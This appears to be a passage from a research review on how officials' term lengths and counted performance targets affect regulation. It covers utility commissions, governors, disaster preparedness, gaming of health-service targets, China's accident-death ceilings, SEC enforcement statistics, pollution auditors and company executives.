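If weak commissioners never ordered reviews, evaluators would treat any review as proof of ability, and even a weak commissioner would want to order one. In the model's equilibrium, weak commissioners therefore follow their evidence some of the time and order no review the rest of the time, so the bias always favours the company.

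The length of the term enters through the weight that a commissioner gives to her reputation. Leaver assumes that she enjoys having made a good decision for as long as she stays in office, and benefits from her reputation for ever afterwards. The weight on reputation is then

δ = 1 / ((1 + i)^(T + 1) − 1)

where T is her term in years and i is the rate at which she discounts the future. At 5%, δ is 3.6 for a four-year term, 2.9 for a five-year term and 1.4 for a ten-year term.

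In the example, following her evidence raises a weak commissioner's chance of a good decision from 40% to 60% but lowers her reputation by 6 points. If she values a good decision as much as being thought certainly able rather than certainly weak, she starts to ignore her evidence some of the time when δ is above 0.20 / 0.06, or about 3.3. She would therefore be honest with a five-year term and slightly too lenient with a four-year one. With these numbers, the distortion is small even for a two-year term, in which she would ignore evidence of low costs about 6% of the time.

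The bias disappears if evaluators learn about mistakes in both directions, because a weak commissioner then can't hide mistakes by erring in one direction. It also disappears if evaluators never learn about mistakes. Leaver therefore suggests independent public audits and more support for consumer groups, who have a reason to complain when a commission is too generous. She also suggests longer contracts and appointing fewer mid-career professionals who are thinking about their next job.

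A safety regulator faces a similar imbalance for most of her term. The owner of a gas plant will tell everyone about a shutdown that turned out to be unnecessary, but has no reason to mention an inspection that should have led to a shutdown and didn't. The difference is that an explosion can publicly expose a lenient mistake. But disasters are rare and her term lasts only four years, so she will probably have left before that happens.

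### Reviews and prices in the American states

Leaver tested her "squawk" model against a capture version, in which companies can bribe their commissioners. Secret deals need trust, which takes time to build, so bribery should be easier when commissioners serve longer. Under the capture model, longer terms should therefore make commissions less likely to order reviews when costs fall, whereas under the squawk model they should make reviews more likely.

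She followed 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Each company served households in only one state, so she could match it with one commission. Her main outcome was whether a company faced a new formal review of its rates in a given year. She measured term length by the term set in statute, not the time commissioners actually served.

A simple comparison supports the squawk model. Five states changed their commissioners' terms during the period, mostly by shortening them. Pennsylvania, for example, cut its term from ten years to five in 1986. In these five states, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% to 5%, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in the 24 states whose terms stayed at six years or more. The extra fall of 26 percentage points has a standard error of about 15 points, so this evidence alone is weak. Leaver also found that in eleven states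 that cut their terms between 1976 and 1988, the share of companies reviewed dropped by about 20 points after the cut.

States that shorten terms may differ from other states in ways that also affect reviews. Leaver controlled for features of the company, the commission and the state, and for whether the company had faced a review the year before. In her most demanding estimates, she compared changes from one year to the next, which removes the effect of anything permanent about a company. In these estimates she also used instruments, which are variables that help predict the suspected cause but affect the outcome only through it. Her instruments were past values of the same variables, such as term lengths and company costs from up to three years earlier. The method assumes that unexplained shocks to reviews do not carry over from year to year, and her tests found no sign that they did.

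Longer terms were never associated with fewer reviews, which counts against the capture model. In most of her estimates, the effect of term length was stronger when a company's costs had recently been falling, as the squawk model predicts. The exception was a simpler set of estimates that used only variation within each company and ignored past reviews. In those estimates, the difference in the effect between falling and rising costs was too uncertain to count as evidence.

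The working paper's estimates imply that the yearly chance of a review rises by an average of 6.3 percentage points when a commission moves from five-year to six-year terms. The rise is 12.4 points for companies whose costs fell most and zero for those whose costs rose most.

The yearbooks that Leaver used don't consistently record who asked for a review, so some of these cases were requested by companies seeking higher prices. To check whether this explained her result, she looked at what households paid and found that prices were 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour lower for each extra year of term. Prices should have been higher if longer terms had mainly encouraged companies to ask for increases.

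The working paper translates this into a saving of $20.50 a year for the average household, which is probably too high because it assumes that a household used 105 million British thermal units of electricity a year. That is about 30,800 kilowatt-hours, which looks more like a household's total energy use, including gas and heating oil. A household that used 9,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year would save about $6.

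Like the working paper, the published article, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), finds that longer terms are associated with more reviews and lower household bills, and it rejects the capture model. The estimates of 6 percentage points and $20 come from the working paper, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Even 6 points is more than the model would lead us to expect. In the version with equal numbers of able and weak commissioners, a weak commissioner ignores evidence of low costs at most half of the time, however much she cares about her reputation. Such evidence turns up half of the time. Removing all concern for reputation could therefore raise the overall chance of a review by at most 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 points, and it would be surprising if one extra year in office achieved half of that. Real commissions may differ from the model, or longer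 terms may also make reviews more likely for some other reason.

Experience could explain the difference, since commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn how to run a review. Leaver accepts that her data can't fully separate this from fear of criticism. Her best counterargument is that reviews dropped suddenly, not gradually, after states shortened terms. The change immediately reduced the time commissioners had left, but not what they knew. A better test, which she left for future research, would follow individual commissioners as their remaining time ran out, while holding their experience constant.

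Leaver found that commissioners with short terms ordered formal reviews less often, even though such reviews are highly visible. They seem to have feared making a visible mistake. If so, short terms distort oversight in a different way from the one people usually worry about. An agency head with the same fear might well prefer counting inspections to closing plants, but Leaver didn't study that choice.

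### Turnover and dismissal

Other research on utility commissions makes the case for long service less clear. In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, Law and Long (2012) examined state laws that restrict the jobs officials can take after leaving government. They found some evidence that commissioners in states with these laws served for less time and were less likely to work in the private sector afterwards.

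Law and Long found that the state laws had no effect on household or commercial electricity prices between 1960 and 1996. Growth in industrial prices slowed for about three years and then returned to its earlier path. If shorter service alone made commissioners lenient, household prices should have risen after the laws passed. But the laws also changed commissioners' career prospects, so this isn't a clean test of tenure. Commissioners may have been less tempted to please future employers, which could have offset any harm from faster turnover.

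Dismissal may also have benefits. *Oust the Louse*, a study of why utility commissioners leave office, found that ousting them appears to lower later electricity prices. This doesn't contradict Leaver, since a state can give commissioners long terms and still remove bad ones. But it suggests that making commissioners impossible to remove would be a mistake, and Leaver doesn't recommend jobs for life. Her data are evidence against capture being the only problem, though it could still become serious once terms are much longer than the ones she observed.

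Electricity prices are also an imperfect measure of good regulation, because low prices can come at the expense of investment.

### Officials who cannot run again

Term limits show what happens when an official loses the chance of reappointment. Alt and colleagues tested their model on American governors, many of whose states had changed their term limits since 1950. Some states went from a limit of one term to two, and others went from no limit to a limit of two. Alt and colleagues could therefore compare first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who couldn't, and make the same comparison among second-term governors.

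Economic growth was lower under governors who couldn't run again, especially those limited to a single term. Taxes and spending fell as governors gained seniority, but among second-term governors, both were higher under those who had reached their term limit than under those who could run again. Both patterns fit a model in which elections encourage effort and also remove some of the weaker governors.

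The same study shows how easily research on tenure can mislead. In 1995 Timothy Besley and Anne Case had found that states spent about $14 more per person, in 1982 dollars, when the governor couldn't run again. When they added later years, the pattern changed greatly. Alt and colleagues point out that 70% of the governors who couldn't run again were in their first term at the start of the period, but only 5% were by the end. Nearly all of the later group had already been re-elected, so voters had had a chance to remove the worst of them. The states that adopted limits during the period also tended to have small governments beforehand.

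Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *Term Limits for Mayors and Fiscal Policy*, Dalle Nogare and Hessami (2014) compared each mayor's behaviour at different times, using data from 106 Italian cities from 1998 to 2010. Spending, including spending aimed at particular groups, was higher before elections in which the mayor could run again. They conclude that the prospect of re-election distorted mayors' behaviour more than it disciplined them. But *Term Limits* (2008) compared heads of government in 52 countries between 1977 and 2000 and found no significant difference in total spending, welfare spending or deficits between those who faced a limit and those who didn't.

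The Italian result is the closest of these to the prediction that officials do more visible things when a decision about their future is near. It concerns money that voters can see, and voters decide those officials' future. But a safety regulator usually depends on a minister or president, who may watch different things and whose own next election may matter more than the regulator's term.

Another reason governors' growth figures are a weak guide to safety regulators is that governors have limited control over their state's economy, and differences in growth depend heavily on events elsewhere. The comparison is still relevant to proposals to give overseers one long, non-renewable term, but it can't settle them, because it is between one four-year term and two, and such proposals would typically involve a single term of seven or ten years.

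### Two-year and four-year governors

Many American states switched from two-year to four-year terms for governors. *Fiscal policy and politicians' term length* (Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin, 2025) draws on differences in when states switched, between 1937 and 2008, to study term length. This addresses term length more directly than research on term limits does, although the states chose when to switch, so the timing was not random.

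Lengthening governors' terms from two years to four reduced state spending and revenue by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP. Most of the reduction came from current spending, which covers running costs such as salaries, and from federal grants. The effect was concentrated in states where the governor expected a close race at the next election.

That last detail fits the idea that governors with short terms were spending to win votes. Governors who expect an easy win have less need to impress voters, much as the safe Argentine deputies cared less about which term they drew. Voters also tend to notice the results of current spending sooner than they notice a new bridge or a replaced water main.

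However, lower spending isn't the same as better government. A state can reduce its running costs by cutting waste or by employing fewer bridge inspectors, and the budget totals would look the same either way.

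## How officials respond when some results are counted and others are not

Research on term length can show how hard officials work or how much they spend, but rarely what they neglect. Records of disaster spending, hospital waiting lists and enforcement cases show neglect better because they cover both the work that voters and superiors reward and the work they ignore. These records sometimes also reveal gaming.

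The studies below provide evidence on whether officials favour visible results and whether relying on those results does damage. None set out to compare officials with long and short tenures, so a short term is at most one possible reason for what the officials did.

### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

An American president can spend money on levees and emergency planning before a flood, or on aid to the victims afterward. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked which kind of spending wins votes. They combined federal spending records, estimates of disaster damage and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for about 3,100 counties. They compared each county with itself at other elections, so the results aren't distorted by the fact that some counties always flood or always vote Republican. They also allowed for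 anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative but not clearly different from zero.

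Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Counties received more relief if they had suffered more damage or had voted more heavily for the president's party. Each extra percentage point of the party's previous vote share was associated with 1.8% more relief. Preparedness spending was not related to damage or vote share.

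Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave Healy and Malhotra a further reason for the growing emphasis on relief. After the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics had attacked the government mainly for failing to help victims. An agency that wants to avoid the same criticism has much more reason to improve its relief work than to strengthen buildings.

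### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the neglected spending was worth. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million nationally, went with a 0.105% fall in disaster damage over the following cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving was

0.00105 × $47.0 billion ≈ $49.4 million

or $7.37 for each dollar spent. A levee lasts longer than one cycle, so they added the savings from later cycles. They assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, which together divide the value of the protection by about 1.47 every four years:

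$7.37/1.47 + $7.37/1.47² + $7.37/1.47³ + … ≈ $15

Other researchers often repeat the $15 figure without its wide margin of error. The 95% interval around the 0.105% runs from about 0.02% to 0.19%, so the saving in the first cycle could be from about $1.60 to $13. The conversion into dollars probably also overstates the saving, because Healy and Malhotra measured spending as the logarithm of one plus the dollars spent per person. In a county that spends $1 per person, a 1% rise in spending raises this measure by only about half a percent. They also note that $15 is an average, and that the best unfunded project probably saves less than those the government has already chosen. Still, preparedness would pay for itself several times over even if the true figure were $5.

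### Why voters ignored preparedness

Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that voters ignored preparedness because they were short-sighted. Relief had about the same effect on votes whether the researchers counted only the year before the election or all three years. Preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no more votes than others, so voters don't seem to have ignored preparedness merely because a later president would get the credit. Larger projects, which should have been easier to notice, did no better either.

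Who received the money mattered more. Direct payments to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to test whether voters would reward preparedness grants paid directly to them, such as money to raise their own house above flood level. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of media coverage, so lack of attention may still explain part of the result.

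A president who wants votes has a reason to prefer flood relief to levees whether the next election is two years away or six, because voters who ignore levees now will still ignore them later. A longer term would therefore help mainly if the president already wanted to prevent floods, or if a flood came during the term and people noticed that the levees held.

Public attention to prevention can rise quickly and then fade. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. (The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall.)

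Governments may be able to make preparedness more popular. In the late 1990s, a FEMA programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and brought local businesses and community leaders into the planning. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats' vote share in participating counties rose by 1.9 points relative to other counties. FEMA chose the communities, though, so something else about them may explain the difference.

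The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes the idea that voters undervalue prevention, and argues that legislators underestimate how much voters want it. If that is right, politicians may neglect preparedness because they wrongly expect voters not to reward it, and better information about voters might do more good than longer terms.

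### Transport and the environment in Chinese cities

Leaders of Chinese cities advance through promotion by their superiors, not elections. In *Incentives and Outcomes*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2013) examined city government spending from 2000 to 2009. Spending on environmental infrastructure visibly improved the environment, but cities emphasized transport far more.

Transport investment was correlated with economic growth, which improved city leaders' chances of promotion, and with land prices, which affect how much a city earns from leasing land. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that environmental spending was unrelated to growth or land prices, and at best unrelated to promotion.

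The environmental benefits were visible in this case, so difficulty of observation can't fully explain the neglect. For officials to pay attention to a result, it also has to matter to whoever decides their future. A regulator could publish an excellent measure of explosion risk and still have a minister who asks only how quickly she approves licences.

These correlations have other possible explanations. A fast-growing city needs more roads, and its leader might earn promotion for the growth whatever he builds. Even a leader who didn't care about promotion might choose roads because the city needs income from land. Wu and colleagues infer that cities would invest more in the environment if it counted explicitly towards promotion, but they didn't observe such a change.

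Zheng, Kahn and colleagues were more optimistic in *Incentivizing China's Urban Mayors to Mitigate Pollution Externalities* (2013). They presented evidence consistent with both the central government and the public pressing city leaders to reduce pollution. The two papers are compatible if this pressure existed but was weaker than the rewards for growth.

Counting one environmental result can also lead officials to neglect others. From 2003 the Chinese government installed several hundred water monitoring stations and used the readings to evaluate local officials. According to UChicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, a summary of research on the programme, officials enforced the rules more strictly on firms that the central government tracked than on other firms. Tracked firms became significantly less productive, while untracked firms kept polluting.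 A minister who looked only at the station readings would have thought the country's rivers were cleaner than they were.

### Four kinds of gaming

Gaming takes at least four forms. The table gives an example of each at the gas plant, assuming an agency judges its inspectors by the number of inspections and the share of relief valves in working order.

| Kind of gaming | What people do | At the gas plant | How an outsider might detect it |
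|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting effort | Neglect work that the indicator leaves out | Inspect the easy valves and skip the ones at the top of a tower | Measure something that the target doesn't cover |
| Reclassifying | Change the category in which a case belongs | List a rusted valve as "out of service", so that it no longer counts as faulty | Compare how different offices sort similar cases |
| Timing | Move work or events to the convenient side of a deadline | Rush through inspections in the last week of December | Look for jumps at the end of the reporting period |
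| Falsifying | Record something untrue | Fill in a form for an inspection that never happened | Measure a sample again |

Officials can shift effort from uncounted work to counted work without falsifying any records, so an audit of the paperwork may find nothing wrong at an agency that has skipped its most important work. Targets are meant to shift effort, so the shift counts as gaming only when the neglected work mattered for the original goal.

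### Targets in English health care

The English health service offers examples of all four. From 2001 the government published an annual star rating for each public health care organisation, based on about 50 measures. A few of these, called "key targets", mattered most. Managers of organisations that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this approach "targets and terror" and compared the reported results with evidence from inquiries, surveys and audits.

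The reported results were impressive. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 the figure was 5.3%, even though more people were using the departments. A target in place since 1996 required ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services still managed only about 40%. After this became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

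Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland provide a comparison, because their health services had no star ratings and didn't penalise managers in the same way. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment, according to official figures. The share who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Waiting times in those three countries had not generally improved.

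#### The spike at eight minutes

An ambulance service that reaches many patients in seven to eight minutes should reach nearly as many in eight to nine, because traffic and distance don't change abruptly at eight minutes. But some services' records showed a spike at eight minutes and far fewer responses just after it. The most likely explanation is that staff had changed times between eight and nine minutes to just under eight. An official inquiry found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services.

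A spike just inside a target can come from real effort as well as from falsification. People may work hardest when they are about to miss a target, and an emergency department can produce a cluster just before four hours by treating patients who have waited three and a half. Bevan and Hood report such a cluster in emergency departments, but it was much less pronounced than the one in ambulance response times. A nearby ambulance crew usually can't save a minute by trying harder, so the ambulance spike is stronger evidence of falsification.

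Looking for spikes also misses cleverer falsification. A service that changed nine-minute responses to random times between five and eight minutes would leave no spike, and only an independent record of its ambulances' movements would expose the falsification.

The same target depended on which calls counted as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls in that category ranged from less than 10% to more than 50% across ambulance services in England. The true share of life-threatening emergencies probably didn't vary that much. Some of the variation could reflect unclear definitions rather than deliberate reclassifying, but either way the services' results weren't comparable.

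#### Trolleys, ambulances and eye appointments

Hospitals had other ways to meet their targets. Patients needing admission were supposed to get a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff felt sure of seeing them within four hours of entering. This delayed the start of the measured wait, and it may have delayed help for other emergencies because the ambulances couldn't leave. Doctors also reported in surveys that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the government's measurement period.

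Some hospitals also falsified records. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organisations and found errors in at least one indicator at 19, and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. An earlier national audit had identified nine organisations that improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of the nine cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

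The clearest harm came from shifting effort toward what was counted. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to its own incident records, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. This is unusually direct evidence that pursuing a visible indicator can make safety worse. The new patients did see a doctor sooner, so a check of the official figure would have found it accurate.

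#### Whether waiting times really fell

Some of the improvement seems to have been real despite the gaming, because patients also reported it. In surveys, 69% of emergency patients in 2002/03 said that a hospital had dealt with them within four hours, and 77% said so in 2004/05. The official figure for 2004/05 was 96%, which probably exaggerated the level of performance.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported progress was genuine. The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, the London university where Bevan works, later said more firmly that waiting times "duly fell, sharply and steadily" under the regime. His account seems the better one for waiting times, but it doesn't settle whether the service as a whole improved. Other care may have suffered, and one study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical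 care.

Waiting times are also an easier case than disaster prevention, because patients want a shorter wait for its own sake and can say whether they got one.

Bevan and Hood could not estimate exactly how common gaming was, because nobody had audited the data systematically. The studies they cite found it in 7% to 33% of organisations. They suggest that people at the centre of government may have avoided looking for it, since evidence of gaming would have spoiled a success they wanted to announce. In the Soviet Union, supervisors ignored or even encouraged false reports from managers who had to meet production targets, because the supervisors' own bosses judged them by the same figures. This is a particular danger for overseers, because a regulator who has told her minister that incidents are down by a third has little reason to check whether the companies reported all of them.

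### China's death ceilings

In 2004 China began giving each province yearly limits on accidental deaths, with separate limits for different kinds of accident. Exceeding a limit would make promotion harder for the province's officials. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with these "death ceilings". In each category, they found many more reported totals just below the ceiling than just above it.

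Honest effort alone is unlikely to produce such a break. Suppose several provinces each have a ceiling of 100 deaths and improve safety until they expect 95. If the deaths happen independently, about 28% of the provinces would still exceed the ceiling by chance. For every four provinces with 96 to 100 deaths, about three would have 101 to 105. The number of provinces at each death toll would fall gradually, with no sharp drop just above 100. Real accidents often kill several people at once, which would make the decline even more gradual.

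Officials can respond during the year, however. In a province with 97 deaths by the end of November, they might order the most dangerous mines to close until January. This would save lives in December, but the mines would be just as dangerous when they reopened. Officials could also postpone the registration of a death until the new year, record it in a category that is still below its ceiling, or hide it. The break at the ceiling is good evidence of manipulation, but by itself it doesn't show which of these methods officials used.

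Fisman and Wang also found evidence that safety incentives can reduce accidental deaths, which fell further in provinces that also gave incentives to municipal officials. The official count might mislead here too, because the incentives give these officials more reason to conceal deaths as well as to prevent them.

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015), an earlier study of individual companies, provides a partial check on whether deaths were being hidden. The worker death rate at politically connected companies was two to three times the rate at unconnected ones, but the gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting safety targets. Deaths were lower in those provinces only at connected companies, which suggests that regulators with more at stake became less willing to overlook violations by powerful companies. A general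 increase in hiding deaths would not obviously produce that pattern, unless connected companies were also much better at hiding them.

The company study also shows how an inspection record can mislead. In years without a fatal accident, connected firms received fewer reports of major safety violations than other firms. In years with a fatal accident, both groups received them at the same rate. Anyone who treated reported violations as a leading indicator of deaths would have thought the connected firms were safer, even though their workers were much more likely to die.

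### Enforcement cases at the end of the year

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, reports how many enforcement cases it brings each year and uses the figure to support its budget requests. In 2014 it announced a record 755 cases and $4.16 billion in penalties. In *Reporting Agency Performance*, Velikonja (2016) examined fifteen years of cases to see what the totals included.

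The SEC often brings more than one proceeding over the same misconduct. For example, it may sue a broker for fraud and then bring another case to ban him from the industry, and its totals counted both. Velikonja linked related proceedings and found that follow-on cases like these had grown from 23% to 34% of the total over the period. For 2010, the SEC reported 144 cases about the sale of securities, of which 69 were follow-on cases. After adjusting for problems like these, Velikonja found no increase in core enforcement between 2002 and 2014. The mix had shifted towards violations that don't require the SEC to show intent and are therefore easier to prove.

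The penalty totals were also too high because they included money that the SEC had waived because defendants couldn't pay, and fines that defendants owed to other bodies. These inflated totals are closest to reclassifying, since the cases and orders existed but were not what readers would assume. The move to easier cases looks more like shifting effort.

The SEC's enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, disagreed, saying that the agency had reported its numbers consistently and openly for years and cared most about the quality of its cases (Insurance Journal, *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics*, 2015). Consistent counting makes it harder to inflate one year's total relative to the last, but it helps less if the share of follow-on cases keeps growing.

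Other agencies also report measures that make them look good. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission reported that it cooperated with criminal prosecutors and other agencies in 100% of investigations. Velikonja found that the commission's calculation included only investigations it had referred to others, so a result of 100% was almost guaranteed.

#### The September spike

The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September. *The SEC's September Enforcement Spike* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), three accounting researchers' summary of their own work, reports that 17.0% of cases came in September. The other eleven months therefore averaged about 7.5% each. The spike appeared in every type of case and every major category of violation.

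*The SEC's September spike* (Donelson, Kubic and Toynbee, 2024) analyzed the rise in enforcement actions at the end of the agency's fiscal year, using a sample of more than 13,000 actions. It found that staff pursued less complex cases in September and agreed to more lenient penalties than at other times of year. Simply filing cases in September instead of October could be harmless, but neither this nor procedural cases fully explained the increase.

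In InvestmentNews' *SEC using 'flawed metrics' to report enforcement actions*, several defence lawyers said that the SEC becomes keen to settle as summer ends. *In September, Securities Watchdogs Bark More, Bite Less*, from Texas McCombs, the business school of two of the researchers, links this rush to the SEC's need to account for the year to congressional committees and justify its next budget.

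The previous year's total may act as an unofficial target, but accounts of the research conflict on how. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports a larger spike when the SEC is ahead of the previous year's pace by the end of August, while a version that Cooley PubCo (2023) quotes says the spike is larger when the agency is behind. The second version makes more sense if staff are trying to beat last year's total, since an agency already ahead has less need to rush. Because of the discrepancy, this detail is weaker evidence than the spike itself.

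The SEC case also shows that an official's horizon can be much shorter than her term. SEC commissioners serve five-year terms, but Congress reviews the agency's results and budget every year. Ten-year terms would not change the September deadline. A multi-year budget, or a committee that asked about something other than the number of cases, would address the problem more directly. Velikonja recommends that Congress stop threatening to cut an agency's budget over yearly changes in enforcement, and that someone outside the agency choose its performance measures.

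### Officials who expect to stay

Long tenures can encourage a different kind of gaming. Bevan and Hood describe the "ratchet effect", in which superiors base next year's target on this year's result, so a manager who expects to stay has a reason not to do too well. They quote a description of Soviet factories: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125".

Suppose a regulator could halve the number of dangerous leaks this year, but her minister would then expect it to halve again next year. She might prefer to cut leaks by 10% a year if she plans to stay for a decade, but she has no such reason to hold back if she will leave in December. In that case, though, she might be tempted to use methods that cause trouble later, since her successor will have to meet the new target.

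Researchers have found ratchet effects in cost targets for British health care in the 1990s. Fisman and Wang looked for one in China's death ceilings, where a province's deaths in one year help predict its ceiling for the next. They found no sign that provinces inflated their deaths to keep future ceilings loose. Officials may not have expected to hold the same post for long, or they may have judged that any extra death would look bad regardless of its effect on next year's ceiling.

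Researchers could use existing records to study the effect of tenure by comparing the SEC's September spike under newly arrived chairs with the spike under chairs about to leave. If short horizons cause the spike, it should grow as a chair's departure approaches, whereas the chair's remaining time should make little difference if the annual budget is the cause.

### Changing who pays the auditor

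An overseer can also try to make an indicator harder to game. The best test of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Traditionally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system with several changes:

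- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random, so that plants could no longer choose them.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other engineers visited some of the plants soon after the audit and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as the reported deaths did in China, but here the researchers could compare the readings with these measurements and confirm that many were false.

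The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people. Plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

The pollution result matters because better reporting alone would not have made anyone safer. Plants presumably expected the regulator to act on honest reports of serious violations. More accurate audits might have much less effect where a regulator can't or won't punish violations.

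The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements would have achieved separately. It does show that an indicator can become much more accurate, and the activity it measures cleaner, without changing how long the regulator's officials serve. The results also appeared within two years, soon enough for an overseer with a four-year term to get some credit for them.

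### Replacing people with monitors

Automatic measurement is another way to reduce falsification. Local officials in China once had considerable opportunity to alter the air pollution readings that their superiors used to judge them. The central government then introduced automatic monitors, a change that Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*

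Cities switched to the new monitors on different days. Greenstone and colleagues made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after a switch. Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, jumped by 35% and stayed higher. Actual pollution is very unlikely to have jumped in city after city on the day each one changed its equipment. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had been about 26% too low. Some of the difference might reflect honest errors in the old system rather than falsification.

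After the switch, residents searched online more often for face masks and air filters. This suggests that the earlier false readings had led some people to take too few precautions, although searches are only a rough sign of what they bought or used.

Automatic monitoring prevents only some kinds of gaming. Officials may still concentrate on reducing pollution near the monitoring stations, as they did with China's rivers. Automatic monitoring also works best where the harm is continuous and a sensor can detect it. No sensor can measure the yearly chance that a gas plant will explode, although a sensor could record the pressure at which each relief valve opens during a test.

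## What company data and surveys show about directors and short horizons

Much like safety regulators, company directors check other people's work, meet only a few times a year, and depend largely on figures that managers prepare. But most research on short horizons inside companies is about executives, whom directors oversee. Research on directors themselves is mostly about how long they have served and how well shareholders have done. Little research on either group covers safety.

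### How directors' terms work

At many American companies, shareholders elect the whole board every year. Others have a staggered board, on which directors serve three-year terms and about a third of the seats are up for election each year. Most of these elections have only as many candidates as seats, so a director who wants to stay usually can.

*Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) examined the boards of 2,222 American firms between 1998 and 2010. The average outside director, one who isn't also a manager of the company, had already served for 8.2 years. If every director stayed equally long and departures were evenly spread, a full stay would last about sixteen years, twice that average. A director with a one-year term may therefore have good reason to expect to still be on the board in ten years. Her formal term is a very poor guide to her horizon unless someone threatens to run a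 candidate against her.

American companies rarely limit how long a director can serve, but some other countries do. According to ISS-Corporate's *Experience or Independence*, regulation limits independent directors to six years in South Korea and nine in the UK. But a British company can keep a director for longer if it explains why her long service hasn't compromised her independence, according to Brookings' *The trend towards board term limits is based on faulty logic*. In France, a director no longer counts as independent after twelve years.

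### Executives who would give up value for smooth earnings

The best-known survey on short horizons in companies is about executives. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, and interviewed 20 more. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother.

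One question described a company that, near the end of a quarter, looked likely to miss its earnings target. About 80% of respondents said their company might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project even at a small cost in value. The question grouped maintenance with other spending, so the 80% figure doesn't show how many would put off repairs. Some executives mentioned deferring maintenance in interviews.

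Another question described a company that could invest in a project with a 16% return when its capital cost 12%. The project was clearly worth doing, but it would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Stock analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
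| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

Executives' willingness to go ahead with the project drops most when it would make their company miss a target it would otherwise hit. But if executives cared only about hitting the target, those at a company already 50 cents short would have no reason to turn the project down. Graham and colleagues were surprised that these executives weren't more willing to go ahead.

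Executives put more weight on their careers than on their bonuses. More than three-quarters agreed that concern for their reputation outside the firm helps explain why managers want to hit earnings targets, while only 40% said the same of employees' bonuses. They also believed that investors expect any well-run company to find an extra cent or two, so a small miss looks like a sign of hidden trouble. This resembles Holmström's model of career concerns. Many executives thought they were choosing the lesser evil, and given how investors react, they may have been right.

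Only 8% of executives said they would alter accounting assumptions to hit a target. One explained that auditors can challenge a company's accounting but not its ordinary business decisions. The survey took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, so executives may also have been reluctant to admit to accounting tricks. If the executive's explanation is right, a strict audit of injury records would still leave managers free to put off expensive repairs.

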